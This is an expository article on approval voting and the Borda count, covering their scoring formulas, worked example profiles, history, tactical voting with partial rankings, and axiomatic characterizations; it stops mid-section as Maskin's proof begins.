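# Approval voting and the Borda count: electing the item with the highest total score

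## The two rules and the terms used to study them

Approval voting and the Borda count are voting rules, procedures by which a group picks one option out of several. Under approval voting, each voter marks all the options they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options from best to worst, an option earns more points the higher it is ranked, and the option with the most points wins. Several scientific societies elect their officers by approval voting, and Slovenia fills two seats of its National Assembly by the Borda count. Both rules are standard subjects in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Both give every option a number from each ballot, add up the numbers, and elect the option with the largest total.

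When a committee of five chooses one of three cities, A, B or C, for its next meeting, the members are the voters and the cities are the items. An item is anything a group can elect, choose or allocate, and an item that is a person standing for office is called a candidate. The profile is the full list of the voters' ballots, or of the preferences behind them. The number of voters is n and the number of items is m, so in this example n is 5 and m is 3.

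An item's total score is the sum of the numbers it gets from all n ballots, and the item with the highest total wins. Sometimes two or more items tie for the highest total, so Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, define the outcome of a vote as the set of all top scorers. They leave open how the group then picks among them, by a coin toss or otherwise. In most real elections the set has one member.

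### How each rule computes its totals

On an approval ballot, voter i names a set Sᵢ of acceptable items. Each item in the set gets one point and every other item gets none, so:

approval score of x = number of voters i with x in Sᵢ

A voter may approve any number of the m items, so there are 2ᵐ possible ballots. Approving every item raises every total by one, which has the same effect on the result as abstaining. Brams and Fishburn therefore count 2ᵐ − 1 effectively different ballots. With three items there are seven, compared with four under the familiar system in which a voter picks one item or abstains.

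A Borda ballot is a ranking of all m items. The item in position r gets m − r points, which is the number of items ranked below it. If rᵢ(x) is the position that voter i gives to x, then:

Borda score of x = (m − r₁(x)) + (m − r₂(x)) + … + (m − rₙ(x))

With three items, the Borda points are 2, 1 and 0; with five, they are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every voter gives m(m − 1)/2 points in total, so the items' totals must add up to n times that number, which provides a check on the arithmetic. In approval voting, the number of points a voter gives depends on how many items they approve.

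The result depends only on the differences in points between positions. Some authors, including Borda, start the scale at one point for the last item instead of zero, which raises every total by n and leaves the order of the items unchanged. The basic rule requires voters to rank the items without ties. Where voters may rank items as equal, a common extension gives each tied item the average of the points for the positions they share, so two items tied for the top of three get 1.5 points each.

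The Borda count is a scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking, never more to a lower position than to a higher one, and elects the item with the largest total. Plurality, the ordinary one-vote system, is the scoring rule with points 1, 0, …, 0. The rule called k-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top k items and none to the rest, so plurality is the case k = 1. Approval voting lets each voter choose k, so it is not a scoring rule in this sense. Weber, in an article also titled *Approval Voting*, uses "scoring rule" more broadly. A rule in Weber's sense is a collection of permitted lists of numbers, from which the voter picks one list and assigns its numbers to the items. For three items, plurality permits only the list 1, 0, 0 and the Borda count only 2, 1, 0, while approval voting permits both 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0.

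### Two profiles

Two small profiles will serve as running examples. Profile 1 has five voters:

- 3 voters rank A over B over C
- 2 voters rank B over C over A

A is first on three ballots and last on two, so its Borda total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6. B is second on three ballots and first on two, so its total is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. C is last on three ballots and second on two, so its total is 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. B therefore wins under the Borda count, while plurality elects A by three votes to two.

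Profile 2 has nine voters:

- 4 voters rank A over B over C
- 3 voters rank B over C over A
- 2 voters rank C over B over A

| Item | Points from the 4 | Points from the 3 | Points from the 2 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 8 |
| B | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 12 |
| C | 4 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |

B wins here too, by a wide margin, although only three of the nine voters ranked it first. Plurality again elects A, with 4 votes to B's 3 and C's 2.

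### Head-to-head majorities

A profile of rankings also shows how any two items compare head to head. The item that more voters rank above the other wins the comparison. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and contemporary of Borda, held that an item that wins all of its comparisons should win the election. Such an item is now called the Condorcet winner, and an item that loses all of its comparisons is called the Condorcet loser.

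In Profile 1, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B. C also loses to B, by 5 to 0, so C is the Condorcet loser. In Profile 2, B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2. A also loses to C by 5 to 4, so A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser.

Neither kind of item has to exist. Brams and Fishburn give the standard example of three voters with the rankings A over B over C, C over A over B, and B over C over A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Brams and Fishburn use a slightly weaker test than the one above, under which an item qualifies if no other item beats it, so several items can qualify at once by tying.

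It was the failure of plurality that led Borda to his rule. The example in Borda's memoir, *On elections by ballot*, has 21 electors and much the same shape as Profile 2. Eight electors put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins on plurality, yet the other thirteen all rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker than either. He counted 3, 2 and 1 points for the three positions and got 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, exactly the reverse of the plurality order. (With 2, 1 and 0 points the totals are 16, 21 and 26.)

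### Where approval stops

A strict ranking determines a voter's honest Borda ballot, but it can be consistent with more than one honest approval ballot. A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third can honestly approve A alone or both A and B. The voter's cutoff is the place in the ranking where approval stops.

Brams and Fishburn call an approval ballot sincere if, whenever it approves an item, it also approves every item the voter likes better. Someone who ranks A over B over C over D and approves only A and C is not voting sincerely, because the ballot skips B. The voter can put the cutoff anywhere, so with m strictly ranked items there are m + 1 sincere ballots, including the two that approve nothing or everything and so cannot affect the result. Sincerity is therefore a weaker requirement for approval ballots than for rankings, where only one ballot is sincere.

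Counting Profile 2 as an approval election requires adding cutoffs to the rankings. Suppose everyone approves their top two. The first four voters approve A and B, and the other five approve B and C. That gives A 4 points, B 9 and C 5, so B wins with the approval of every voter. This is also the 2-approval result, since every voter approves exactly two items. Other sincere cutoffs on the same rankings make A or C the winner, so the rankings alone don't determine the approval result.

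Voters with dichotomous preferences divide the items into two levels, good and bad, and are indifferent among the items within each level. The cutoff raises no difficulty for them, because an approval ballot that names exactly the good items fully expresses their preferences. Brams and Fishburn call preferences with three levels trichotomous and those with four or more multichotomous, and much of what they prove about approval voting depends on which kind the voters have. They think it reasonable to expect many voters to have only two or three levels when there are few candidates. With three candidates this is trivially true, since nobody can have more than three levels, but it gives little indication of how many voters have just two. Every voter in Profiles 1 and 2 has three.

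### Where the rules came from

The Borda count was proposed centuries before Jean-Charles de Borda described it. In a tract from before 1283, which Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited and translated in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull had the electors of a prelate compare the candidates two at a time and gave one point to the winner of each comparison. This method is not a Borda count, because it counts the majorities a candidate wins regardless of their size. Llull's novel *Blanquerna* describes an election more loosely, and McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, find that the description could fit either method. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa, who knew one of Llull's texts, clearly described a Borda count in 1433–34. He proposed that the princes who elected the king of the Romans should give 1 point to the nominee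 they thought least fit, 2 to the next, and so on up to the best. They would vote in secret on paper ballots, which were still something of a novelty, as Hägele and Pukelsheim relate in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008), edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto. Borda read his paper to the French Academy of Sciences on 21 July 1784, one week after Condorcet had announced a book on elections there. The Academy printed the paper that year in its delayed volume for 1781, with a note that Borda had presented the ideas in June 1770. According to Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, no historian has found a trace of that earlier presentation, so the dates 1770 and 1781 that often accompany the rule deserve some caution. The Academy's successor, the Institute, adopted the method for its own elections in 1795, according to the Mathematical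 Association of America.

The name and theory of approval voting date from the 1970s, but similar rules were used earlier. In the papal conclaves of 1294 to 1621, for example, a cardinal could vote for several men at once. In 1970 the conservative James Buckley won a New York seat in the United States Senate with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates split the other 61 percent. A year later a candidate for mayor of Ithaca, New York, won with 29.1 percent. Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell who had supported losing candidates in both elections, proposed approval voting in response and coined the term in 1971. Several other analysts arrived at the idea independently during the decade, as Brams (1993) notes in *Approval Voting and the Good Society*. Brams had been studying negative voting, in which each voter casts one vote either for or against a single candidate.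 With three candidates this is equivalent to approval voting, because a vote against one has the same effect as a vote for each of the other two. In 1978 Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn published an article in the *American Political Science Review* that compared approval voting with every other single-ballot system in which voters mark names without ranking them. These systems range from plurality to unusual ones, such as a rule that allows a vote for one candidate or for three but not for two.

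## What an approval score and a Borda score count

An item's approval score is the number of voters who approve it, so it lies between 0 and n. Its Borda score is the number of pairs consisting of a voter and another item that this voter ranks lower. This score ranges from 0, when every voter puts the item last, to n(m − 1), when every voter puts it first. Grouping the pairs in different ways gives several formulas for the same total, one of which relates the Borda score to approval voting.

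### Four ways to compute a Borda total

The usual formula, which adds up m − rᵢ(x) over the voters, groups the pairs by voter.

The pairs can also be grouped by rival. Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. Every pair involves exactly one rival y, so:

Borda score of x = sum of N(x, y) over all other items y

In Profile 2, five voters rank B above A and seven rank B above C, which gives B its 12 points. Borda proved the equivalence for three candidates and remarked that it evidently holds for more. Barnett suggests in *The French Connection* that Borda may have included the head-to-head version to reassure sceptics, since nobody disputes how to settle a vote between two candidates. For practical use Borda preferred rankings, because voting separately on every pair soon requires too many votes, with 45 needed for ten candidates.

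This second formula uses only the head-to-head numbers, so two profiles with the same numbers have the same Borda totals, even if their rankings are quite different. The size of each majority also matters. Among nine voters, beating a rival 9 to 0 earns four more points than beating it 5 to 4, while under Llull's method both wins are worth one point.

A third formula uses the item's average position. Adding up m − rᵢ(x) over all n voters gives nm minus the sum of the positions, so:

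Borda score of x = n × (m − average position of x)

The Borda winner is therefore the item with the best average position. B's positions in Profile 2 add up to 15, so its Borda score is 9 × 3 − 15 = 12. Some statistical work on rankings uses this form. *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016), for example, orders items by average Borda score and also defines a reverse score, the position minus one, for which lower is better.

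The fourth formula adds up k-approval scores. An item in position r is among a voter's top k whenever k is at least r. Of the cutoffs from 1 to m − 1, exactly m − r satisfy this, and m − r is also the item's number of Borda points. Hence:

Borda score of x = 1-approval score + 2-approval score + … + (m − 1)-approval score

The sum leaves out k = m, which would give every item a point from every voter. In Profile 2, B gets 3 points when everyone approves one item and 9 when everyone approves two, again 12 in all. The four calculations agree for the other two items as well:

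| Item | Points by position | Head-to-head votes | nm − sum of positions | k-approval scores, k = 1 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 0 + 0 | 4 + 4 | 27 − 19 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| B | 4 + 6 + 2 | 5 + 7 | 27 − 15 | 3 + 9 | 12 |
| C | 0 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 2 | 27 − 20 | 2 + 5 | 7 |

A group that must pick a single k loses part of the sum that makes up the Borda score, but some choices of k come closer to the Borda result than others. Assuming that every ranking is equally likely, Gehrlein (1981) found in *Borda Efficiency of Constant Scoring Rules with Large Electorates* that k-approval most often elects the Borda winner when everyone votes for half of the items. Gehrlein also found that voting for k items and voting against k items agree with the Borda count equally often. With three items, plurality and 2-approval are therefore equally likely to elect the Borda winner.

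### Why the scale of the points does not matter

Multiplying all points by a positive number b and then adding a constant a to each does not change the order of the items. With n voters, an item's total goes from T to bT + na, and na is the same for every item. Borda wrote his points in this general form, as a, a + b and a + 2b for the last, second and first of three places. He then set both a and b to 1, since their values don't affect the comparison.

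The constant can even vary from ballot to ballot, since adding 5 to every item on one voter's ballot raises every total by 5. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, use this freedom for ballots on which voters compare only some of the items. In their example, two voters give three items totals of 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying all points on each ballot by 4 and then subtracting 1 changes the totals to 6, 2 and 2. Adding 2 to every item on the first ballot alone instead changes them to 4, 3 and 3, so the same item wins in all three cases.

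The multiplier b has to be the same for everyone, because doubling one voter's points amounts to counting that voter twice. The constant has to go to every item on the ballot. (Shifts stop being harmless when people receive bundles of items, since a constant added to each item's value favours larger bundles.)

One rescaling makes the link with approval voting easy to see. Double the usual points and subtract m − 1, and an item in position r gets

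2(m − r) − (m − 1) = (m − r) − (r − 1)

which is the number of items ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three items, the points are 2, 0 and −2. This version is called the symmetric Borda score. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, give the conversion back: halve an item's symmetric total and add n(m − 1)/2. In Profile 2 the symmetric totals are −2 for A, 6 for B and −4 for C. They add up to zero, and each is the sum of the item's head-to-head margins. B beats A by 1 vote and C by 5.

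### Random cutoffs turn approval voting into the Borda count

Suppose that each voter draws a cutoff k at random, with every value from 1 to m − 1 equally likely, and approves their top k items. An item in position r gets approval if k is at least r, which happens for m − r of the m − 1 possible values. Adding the probabilities over all voters gives:

expected approval score of x = Borda score of x ÷ (m − 1)

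The item with the highest expected approval is therefore the Borda winner. In Profile 2 the expected scores are 4 for A, 6 for B and 3.5 for C. The programmer David MacIver makes this argument in his blog post *The Borda Count as a Randomized Limit of Approval Voting* and notes that the electorate must be large enough for the randomness to average out.

With only nine voters, B wins outright in 441 of the 512 equally likely combinations of cutoffs in Profile 2, or about 86 percent. A always gets exactly 4 approvals, because the other five voters rank it last and no cutoff includes the last item. B gets 3 for certain, plus an even chance of one more from each of the other six voters. If the electorate grows while the rankings keep the same proportions, B's probability of winning outright approaches 1, because the expected gaps between the items' scores grow in proportion to the number of voters,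 while the random variation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

The result also depends on voters drawing their cutoffs uniformly. The expected approval for position r is the probability that k is at least r, so with a different distribution, approval voting matches a different scoring rule on average. If every voter draws k = 1, that rule is plurality. The draw must also be unrelated to the voter's ranking. In Profile 2, if only the three voters who rank B first approve a second item, C wins with 5 approvals to A's 4 and B's 3.

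MacIver calls the model highly unrealistic. He thinks it might be roughly valid with three or four candidates, but with more, he would expect most people to approve either very few or nearly all of them. The derivation is more useful for interpreting the Borda score. Divided by m − 1, the score is the approval an observer might expect an item to receive if they knew everyone's ranking but had no idea how far down it each person would approve.

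### Two-level rankings turn the Borda count into approval voting

The link in the other direction needs no randomness. Suppose a voter has dichotomous preferences and approves s of the m items. The approved items tie at the top of the ranking and the rest tie at the bottom. Under the symmetric score:

- an approved item has m − s items below it and none above, so it gets m − s points
- a disapproved item has none below it and s above, so it gets −s points

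The difference is m points, whatever the size of s. If voter i approves sᵢ items, then over the whole profile:

symmetric Borda score of x = m × approval score of x − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The sum in brackets is the same for every item, so the two rules elect the same winner. For example, when every voter in Profile 2 approves two items, the approval scores are 4, 9 and 5, and the sum in brackets is 18. The symmetric totals are −6, 9 and −3, which rank the items in the same order.

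Subtracting the number of items above keeps the gap between approved and unapproved items the same on every ballot. If a rule counted only the items below, a voter who approved one of ten items would put it 9 points ahead of the others, while a voter who approved nine would put them only 1 point ahead of the tenth. Averaging the points of tied items also keeps the gap constant, at m/2, which is half the gap under the symmetric score.

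Vorsatz (2006), in *Scoring rules on dichotomous preferences*, shows that the two rules elect the same items when voters have dichotomous preferences. Bubboloni and Gori (2024), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, extend the comparison to other kinds of ballot. The same score, the number of items below an item minus the number above it, gives plurality when each voter puts one item above all the others, which tie. It gives anti-plurality, which elects the item with the fewest last places, when each voter puts one item below all the others. One theorem about this score also yields, for each of these rules, a set of axioms that only that rule satisfies.

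### Tied and incomplete rankings

When voters may rank as many candidates as they like, many rank only some of them. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014) reports that in the 1992 general election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates, voters ranked about five on average and only 8.3 percent ranked them all. That election did not use the Borda count, but any Borda election that allows partial rankings needs a way to score them.

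Suppose a voter in an election with five items ranks A over B over C and leaves out D and E. Three methods are common:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for unranked items | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shrinking points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging treats D and E as tied for the last two positions, worth 1 and 0 points, and gives the same result as the symmetric score. With shrinking points, usually called the modified Borda count, a voter who ranks k items gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to 1. *The Borda Class*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, describes another version, which gives each unranked item the points for the next free position. The ballot above would then score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. These are the shrinking points plus 1 for every item, so the two versions always elect the same winner.

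The methods differ in how far they put a ranked item ahead of an unranked one. On a full ballot with A first and D and E at the bottom, A leads one of them by 3 points and the other by 4. On the short ballot, which leaves D and E unranked, A leads both by 4 points if unranked items get zero, by 3.5 with averaging and by 3 with shrinking points. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, object that two of the methods assign fewer points in total to short ballots than to full ones. The total doesn't itself affect the result, because adding the same number of points to every item on a ballot leaves the leads unchanged. The leads affect the result and also create the incentives.

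When unranked items get zero, a voter who wants one particular item to win does best to name only that item, which then gets the full m − 1 points while every rival gets nothing. In Profile 2, if the four voters who rank A first leave B and C off their ballots, B's total falls from 12 to 8 and A ties with it for the win. B would still win with averaging (A 8, B 10, C 9) or with shrinking points (A 4, B 8, C 7). Narodytska and Walsh report that the French Academy dropped the Borda count partly because members had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists. Emerson (2013) points out in *The original Borda count and partial voting* that if everyone names a single item, the count becomes a plurality vote, the system Borda wanted to replace. Emerson credits Borda with foresight for giving 1 point to the last preference a voter casts, which amounts to shrinking points on a short ballot,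 but in Borda's own examples every elector ranks all the candidates.

Scoring unranked items at zero can also elect a Condorcet loser, which the Borda count never does with full rankings. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, nine voters choose among four items. Four voters rank only A. The other five rank A last and split their points equally among the other three items. A wins with 12 points to 10 for each of the others, although it loses every head-to-head comparison by 5 to 4. Averaging would give each of the other items 4 more points, and A would lose.

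This method also depends on where the scale starts. If the last position on a full ballot is worth 1 point and an unranked item still gets zero, only ranked items gain the extra point, which can change the winner. Fox and Bruyns found a case in a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, with just two candidates. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for an unranked candidate, Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters named only one candidate. With 1 point for first place and 0 otherwise, Aguilar wins. Averaged and shrinking points don't have this problem, since moving the start of the scale changes every item's score on a ballot by the same amount.

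Under averaging, a voter who names only A in the five-item election gives 1.5 points to each of the other items. Compared with a full ranking, the voter's second choice gets 1.5 points fewer and their last choice gets 1.5 more. Stopping early therefore helps A against a strong second choice, but it can backfire if A's main rival is near the bottom of the voter's ranking.

Awarding fewer points on shorter ballots removes the incentive to stop early. If a voter drops the last few items from a ballot, each item still on it loses one point for every item dropped. No other item loses more than that, so the voter's favourite doesn't gain on any of them. Voters instead have an incentive to list more items, even ones they know nothing about, because each item added at the end gives every item already ranked one more point. The Irish Green Party has elected its chair by this method.

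Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023 to see how often ranking fewer candidates could help voters. The original elections used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates candidates one at a time and passes their ballots on to the next choice. Supporters of a losing candidate could have made that candidate win by shortening their ballots in 46.6 percent of the elections when unranked candidates got zero (with 1 point for last place), in 22.3 percent with averaging, and in none with shrinking points. But with shrinking points, some voters could have elected a compromise candidate by moving that candidate to the top of their ballots in 20.4 percent of the elections, compared with 13.8 percent with averaging. These figures assume that large groups of voters know the other ballots and act together, so they probably overstate how often manipulation would succeed. The three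 methods and two versions that give extra weight to the top places all chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections.

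## The axioms that single out each rule

An axiom is a condition that a voting rule must satisfy on every profile. A characterization is a theorem showing that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. Anyone who accepts all the axioms must accept the rule, so critics of the rule have to say which axiom they reject. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty characterizations of score-based methods. Many of them, including the best-known results on approval voting and the Borda count, use the axiom of consistency.

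### From consistency to adding scores

Suppose two separate groups vote on the same items under the same rule, and the groups have at least one winner in common. Consistency requires that exactly the common winners win when the groups merge. If f(P) is the set of winners in profile P, and P + Q is the profile that merges P and Q, then:

f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q), whenever f(P) and f(Q) have an item in common

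If two separate groups of voters both elect A, the merged group must elect A. If one group has A and B tied while the other elects A alone, the merged group must elect A alone.

Every rule that adds scores is consistent. An item's total in the merged group is the sum of its totals in the two groups. A common winner has the highest total in each group, so no item can have a higher sum. Under the Borda count, for example, Profiles 1 and 2 both elect B, and B also wins when they are merged, with 19 points to A's 14 and C's 9.

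John Smith in 1973 and H. Peyton Young in 1975 published a theorem that proves the converse, that consistency and two other axioms together require adding scores. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange ballots, and neutrality requires that renaming the items rename the winners in the same way. Any rule on rankings that satisfies all three axioms must give each position in a ranking a fixed number of points and elect the item with the highest total. The rule may break ties with a second set of points, any remaining ties with a third, and so on.

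Continuity excludes these tie-breaks. It requires that if a group elects A alone, enough copies of that group can outvote any other group. Plurality with ties broken by second places violates this. If one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks B over C over A, then A and B tie on first places, and B wins on second places. But if we copy this pair any number of times and add a single voter who ranks A first, A wins by one first place. No number of copies is enough to outvote that voter.

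*The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) gives a proof for rules that rank all the items. Anonymity means that only the number of voters who hold each ranking matters, so a profile can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per possible ranking. By consistency, if A finishes ahead of B at two points, it also finishes ahead at every mixture of them. The profiles where A finishes ahead therefore form a convex region, as do those where B finishes ahead. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and its equation gives the score for each position. If the rule still ranks one item above the other on the boundary, the same argument applies there and gives the scores for breaking ties.

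The theorem allows any fixed points for each rank, even points that increase towards the bottom of the ranking. A further condition can exclude these, such as requiring that a rule never place one item below another that everyone likes less. Plurality, the Borda count and many other scoring rules meet this condition, and Merlin lists axioms that distinguish between them. Plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and consistency and keeps the same winners after removing an item that everyone ranks below some other item. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

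### Young's theorem on the Borda count

In 1974 Young had already characterized the Borda count directly. It is the only rule on rankings that satisfies neutrality, consistency and two other axioms:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's top item is the only winner.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head comparison is a tie, every item wins.

The Borda count satisfies cancellation because an item's total is the sum of its head-to-head votes, but plurality violates it. If one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A, every comparison is a tie, but plurality elects only A and C. Anyone who thinks B should win here as a compromise would reject cancellation. Anonymity is not on the list because the other axioms imply it.

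The proof has three steps. The first shows that the winners depend only on the head-to-head margins. Let P and Q be two profiles with the same margins, and let R be a group of voters who reverse the rankings in Q. Every comparison is a tie in both Q + R and P + R, so by cancellation, every item wins in each of these merged groups. By consistency, adding either of them to another group leaves that group's winners unchanged. Therefore P + Q + R has the same winners as both P and Q.

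The second step removes cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves these margins unchanged, so neutrality requires that either all three items win or none does. With three items, all must win. (With more items, a further renaming that reverses the cycle leads to the same conclusion.) Adding or removing a cycle therefore never changes the winners, and the margins that remain depend only on the Borda totals. In Profile 2, C beats A by 5 votes to 4, but A has 8 Borda points to C's 7. The margins include a cycle of 5/3 of a vote in which C beats A. Without this cycle, A would beat C by 2/3 of a vote. Taking three copies of the profile turns these fractions into whole votes and doesn't change the winners.

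Faithfulness then determines whether the highest or lowest total wins. The symmetric Borda totals in Profile 2 are 6 for B, −2 for A and −4 for C. Two simpler groups of voters can together produce the same totals. In the first, B leads A and C by 8 points each. In the second, A and B are level and lead C by 2. The first group can be made up, in the right proportion, of voters who all rank B first and place A and C second equally often. By faithfulness and consistency, they elect B alone. The second group must elect A and B. If C won there, adding voters who rank C first until all three items had equal totals would make C the only winner, whereas neutrality requires a three-way tie. B is the only winner the two groups share, so B wins in Profile 2. Any other profile splits in the same way into groups whose only common winners are the items with the highest Borda total.

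### The same axioms on approval ballots

Almost the same axioms characterize approval voting. On approval ballots, faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, the items that voter approves win. Cancellation requires that every item win when all have the same number of approvals. Fishburn proved that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms together with consistency and neutrality. In 2006 Carlos Alós-Ferrer gave a simpler proof that does not assume neutrality, as Nathan (2023) notes in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*.

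Two profiles with the same approval scores must have the same winners, by the argument from the first step above, with each ballot now opposed by one that approves all the other items. We can therefore find the winners of any profile from a simpler one with the same scores. When everyone in Profile 2 approves their top two items, the scores are 4 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. Four ballots for all three items, one for B and C, and four for B alone give the same scores. By faithfulness, each of these ballots on its own elects exactly the items it names. B is the only item on all nine, so by consistency B wins. For any other profile, let the first ballot name every item with at least one approval, the second every item with at least two, and so on up to the highest score. Only the top scorers appear on every ballot, so they win.

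Bubboloni and Gori derive both theorems from a single result about networks. In their network, each item is a point, and an arrow from x to y carries the number of voters who think x at least as good as y. An item's symmetric Borda score is its outgoing total minus its incoming total. Under mild technical conditions, only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation: elect the items with the highest score, elect those with the lowest, or elect everything. Faithfulness excludes the last two, but so does the much weaker condition that, on at least one profile, the rule agrees with the highest-score rule and differs from the other two. When voters submit rankings, the result is Young's theorem, and when they submit approval ballots, it is Fishburn's. These axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one of the two rules to the other, since the type of ballot determines which rule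 they select.

### Other routes to approval voting

In *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, Brandl and Peters (2022) give eight characterizations, all using consistency, and derive each from a theorem in which disjoint equality replaces cancellation. Disjoint equality requires that when there are only two voters and they approve no item in common, all the items that either of them approves tie for the win. Together with consistency and faithfulness, it singles out approval voting. A 2021 lecture by Dominik Peters lists three axioms that can replace disjoint equality if the rule is also anonymous and neutral. One is strategyproofness, which means that no voter gains by misreporting. The other two require that adding a copy of an item, or deleting a losing item, not upset the result.

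In *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, Vorsatz characterizes approval voting without using consistency. Approval voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral, strategyproof and strictly monotone. Strict monotonicity is a condition on how the rule responds to added support. Vorsatz presents this result as an extension of a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, who used similar axioms to characterize majority rule with two items.

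These results make a strong case for approval voting if voters have dichotomous preferences. A review of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* questions that assumption with an example based on work by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Five voters grade two candidates:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
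| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If voters approve everyone who is at least acceptable, A wins by 5 to 4. If they approve only those who are at least good, B wins by 3 to 2. The reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary outcomes. The example weakens the case for faithfulness, though it doesn't refute any of the theorems. If voter 5 were the only voter and approved both candidates, faithfulness would require a tie, even though this voter prefers B. The tie would be correct if there were only two levels of preference.

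All these theorems take the approval ballot as given, which makes it hard to compare approval voting with the Borda count. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, avoid this by treating a ballot as any signal a voter might send, be it a ranking, a set of grades or a list of names. They begin with three axioms:

- Consistency, as before.
- Unbiasedness, which combines versions of anonymity and neutrality.
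- No single voter overrides: when one voter joins, at least one of the previous winners must still be among the winners.

Only endorsement rules satisfy all three axioms. An endorsement rule converts each ballot into a set of endorsed items and elects the items with the most endorsements. Plurality and approval voting are both endorsement rules. Two further axioms leave only approval voting. One requires that every ballot have an opposing ballot such that the two together leave all the items tied. The other requires that if a sole voter can elect a set of items, that voter can also elect any smaller part of it.

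The Borda count satisfies all of these axioms except the one about single voters. If the only voter ranks A over B over C, A wins. If a second voter ranks B over C over A, the totals for A, B and C become 2, 3 and 1, and B wins alone. Under approval voting, a new voter can add at most one point to an item, so a previous winner that led by a point is at worst tied. Ceron and Gonzalez describe the axiom as a democratic principle, since a single voter should not overrule the majority. But a Borda lead of one point need not reflect a majority. In the example, one voter ranked A over B and the other ranked B over A. Those who think rankings carry information about how much voters prefer one item to another will see no reason for a tie.

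### Maskin's case for counting the items in between

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more items, no rule for turning a profile into a group ranking of all the items satisfies all four of these conditions. The rule must work for every profile, it must rank x above y if everyone does, and no voter may be a dictator. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks those two items.

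The Borda count satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth. In Profile 1, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the three voters who rank A over B over C moved C between A and B, A would beat B by 6 to 4, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the flaw is in Arrow's condition. C's position may indicate how strongly these voters prefer A to B, and Arrow's condition prevents a rule from using that information.

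Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence. If each voter keeps x and y in the same order from one profile to another, with the same number of items between them, the group's ranking of x and y must also stay the same. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the gap in points between two items on a ballot is one more than the number of items between them. Plurality and instant-runoff voting violate it.

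In the argument about intensity, a spectator sees only the rankings and wants to estimate how much a voter prefers x to y. The voter has a utility for each of three items, drawn from a probability distribution that the spectator doesn't know. Maskin assumes that the distribution is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the names of the items leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the three utilities are r > t > s, the gap between x and y is r − s when z lies between them, r − t when z is below both, and t − s when z is above both. By exchangeability, each arrangement of the same three values is equally likely, so the gap is larger on average when z lies between x and y.

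The other axioms in Maskin's theorem are weak enough that most standard rules satisfy them. The rule must work for every profile and satisfy anonymity, neutrality and continuity. It must be positively responsive, so that if x and y are tied and some voters move x above y, x finishes ahead. It must also satisfy ranking consistency: if separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, the item at the top of that ranking must also come top when the groups merge. This is much weaker than Young's consistency, and even several rules that always elect the Condorcet winner satisfy it. Adding modified independence leaves only the Borda count. It excludes instant-runoff voting, for example, which satisfies all the other axioms.

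Maskin illustrates the proof with profiles that contain only three rankings:

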